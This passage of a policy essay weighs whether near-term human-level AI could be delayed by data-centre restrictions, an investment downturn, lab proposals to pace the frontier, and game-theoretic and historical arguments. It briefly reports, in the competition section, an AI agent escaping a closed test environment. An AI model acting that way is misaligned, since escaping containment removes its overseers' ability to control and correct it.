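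States can do much more to restrict data centres. Texas's outgoing governor told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits in September. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to impose restrictions account for about 45% of planned American capacity.

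Even state bans would come too late to affect 2027 much. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, count 33.8 gigawatts of datacenter capacity due that year in the 20 leading states, about three-quarters of it already under construction. For 2028 they expect 62.2 gigawatts across the country, most of which builders have not started. If the states in Goldman's list blocked 45% of that, about 34 gigawatts would remain, roughly as much as in 2027. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' forecasts, but it suggests that a severe backlash would keep construction from growing but would not halt it.

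The November votes would change the pace of research only if several large states passed restrictions that lasted into 2028 and developers could not find sites elsewhere in America or abroad. AI companies would also have to respond by cutting research, and they might well cut free chatbots first.

### Money

Companies buy chips and build data centres years before they know how much these investments will earn. Epoch AI reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding, so they depend more on what lenders and investors think of AI.

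Investors became much less confident in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their initial public offering price of $83.

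A fall in share prices would slow research if it made borrowing so expensive, or selling shares so unattractive, that companies cancelled orders or left data centres unfinished. It would not affect chips already installed. The last row of the table would apply if companies merely stopped increasing the amount of computing power they buy each year. Because newer chips give more computing power per dollar, spending would probably have to fall somewhat for that to happen, but it would not have to collapse.

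An AI crash on the scale of the dot-com crash could delay human-level AI by years, but the chips, the published methods and most of the researchers would still be there. In the crash that began in 2000, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value in two and a half years, telecoms companies cut their investment sharply, and some went bankrupt. People still used the internet more every year, partly over cables that the bankrupt companies had laid.

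### Proposals to slow down on purpose

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories and lists Amodei and Pachocki among them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field (Fortune, 2026). They wanted those tools to be available but did not ask for a pause.

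*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) goes further, proposing a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Government or licensed testers could block a release or even a training run. The law would also impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one, and set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching gains in safety.

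The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months, and a 90-day wait stops all its research each time. Each generation would then take nine months, and four years of progress would take six. Patel's forecast for 2030 would move to about the end of 2032, which is still near-term. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The thresholds could matter far more, since a company that never showed adequate safety would never be allowed to proceed.

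Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January, and it will wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it to improve later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would delay it by a total of 12 weeks.

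OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. Altman and Brockman want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. These limits might not delay human-level AI, because they concern what comes after it. But they could apply earlier if people became unable to monitor what models were doing, which is the test OpenAI suggests for the first threshold.

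Opponents of AI regulation have delayed it so far. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him, and legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but the president can veto what they pass. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the AI chips, rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, while Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported it. Amodei considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

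### An unlikely choice is still a choice

Human-level AI is not inevitable in the near term if people could still make a choice that would delay it past 2036, even if they probably never will. Similarly, a couple with a wedding booked for Saturday will almost certainly marry, but the marriage isn't inevitable, because either of them could still call it off.

A serious objection is that stopping AI would take thousands of people in rival companies and countries, and none of them could do it alone. Continued progress could therefore be practically certain even though each of them is free to quit, just as a weekday traffic jam can be practically certain even though every driver is free to stay home.

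Governments can restrict the use of AI. In the summer of 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reports. These measures applied to finished models and did not stop research, but they show that a government can make a leading company withdraw a valuable model almost at once.

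### Why competition makes restraint unstable

The usual reply is that rivals would punish anyone who held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model of the problem. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is what company A gains and the second is what company B gains:

| | B slows down | B races |
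|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down.

Actual companies' leads are short enough to make this a real worry. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks can be a large part of a lead. Parekh reports that, in the same essay, Amodei says America is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

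In the same model, a law that fined companies 2 points for racing would change the result. Racing would then earn a company 2 points if its rival slowed down and −1 if its rival raced. Slowing down would earn it 3 and 0, so both companies would slow down out of self-interest. No such law can bind two countries, so they have to rely on a treaty and on their ability to check each other's compliance.

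A fine may not be necessary if the companies are as worried about losing control of AI as they claim. Suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to a company, because the winner might lose control of its own system. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it were sure the other would, and would race only for fear of being left behind. Reliable inspection could remove that fear. Amodei's embedded evaluators and Pachocki's common measure of prediction error are attempts to provide it, though companies can manipulate the measure.

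Competition is a strong reason to expect companies to keep developing AI, and it makes a lasting halt unlikely. But it doesn't make human-level AI inevitable, because governments can change companies' incentives.

### Human cloning and the hydrogen bomb

People have held back at least one technology that looks feasible, human cloning. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a team in China announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Thirty years after Dolly's birth, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Many countries forbid human cloning, and most scientists consider it dangerous for the child. Countries also give up little by holding back, because a country without human clones doesn't fall behind in trade or war and has no reason to fear a neighbour that produces them.

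In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them in January 1950, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device the next year. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, later wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did.

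AI is more like nuclear weapons than cloning, because it could bring both profit and military power. But the Cold War rivals agreed on some limits. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from a distance. They also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years in laboratories that were easy to hide.

The largest AI projects are hard to hide today because they need enormous buildings and as much electricity as a city. Better methods will gradually change that. If they cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years, and inspectors might never find it. A ban would slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips to test them. Even so, governments would probably find the ban harder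 to enforce each year, and they would need to enforce it for ten years to delay human-level AI past the near term.
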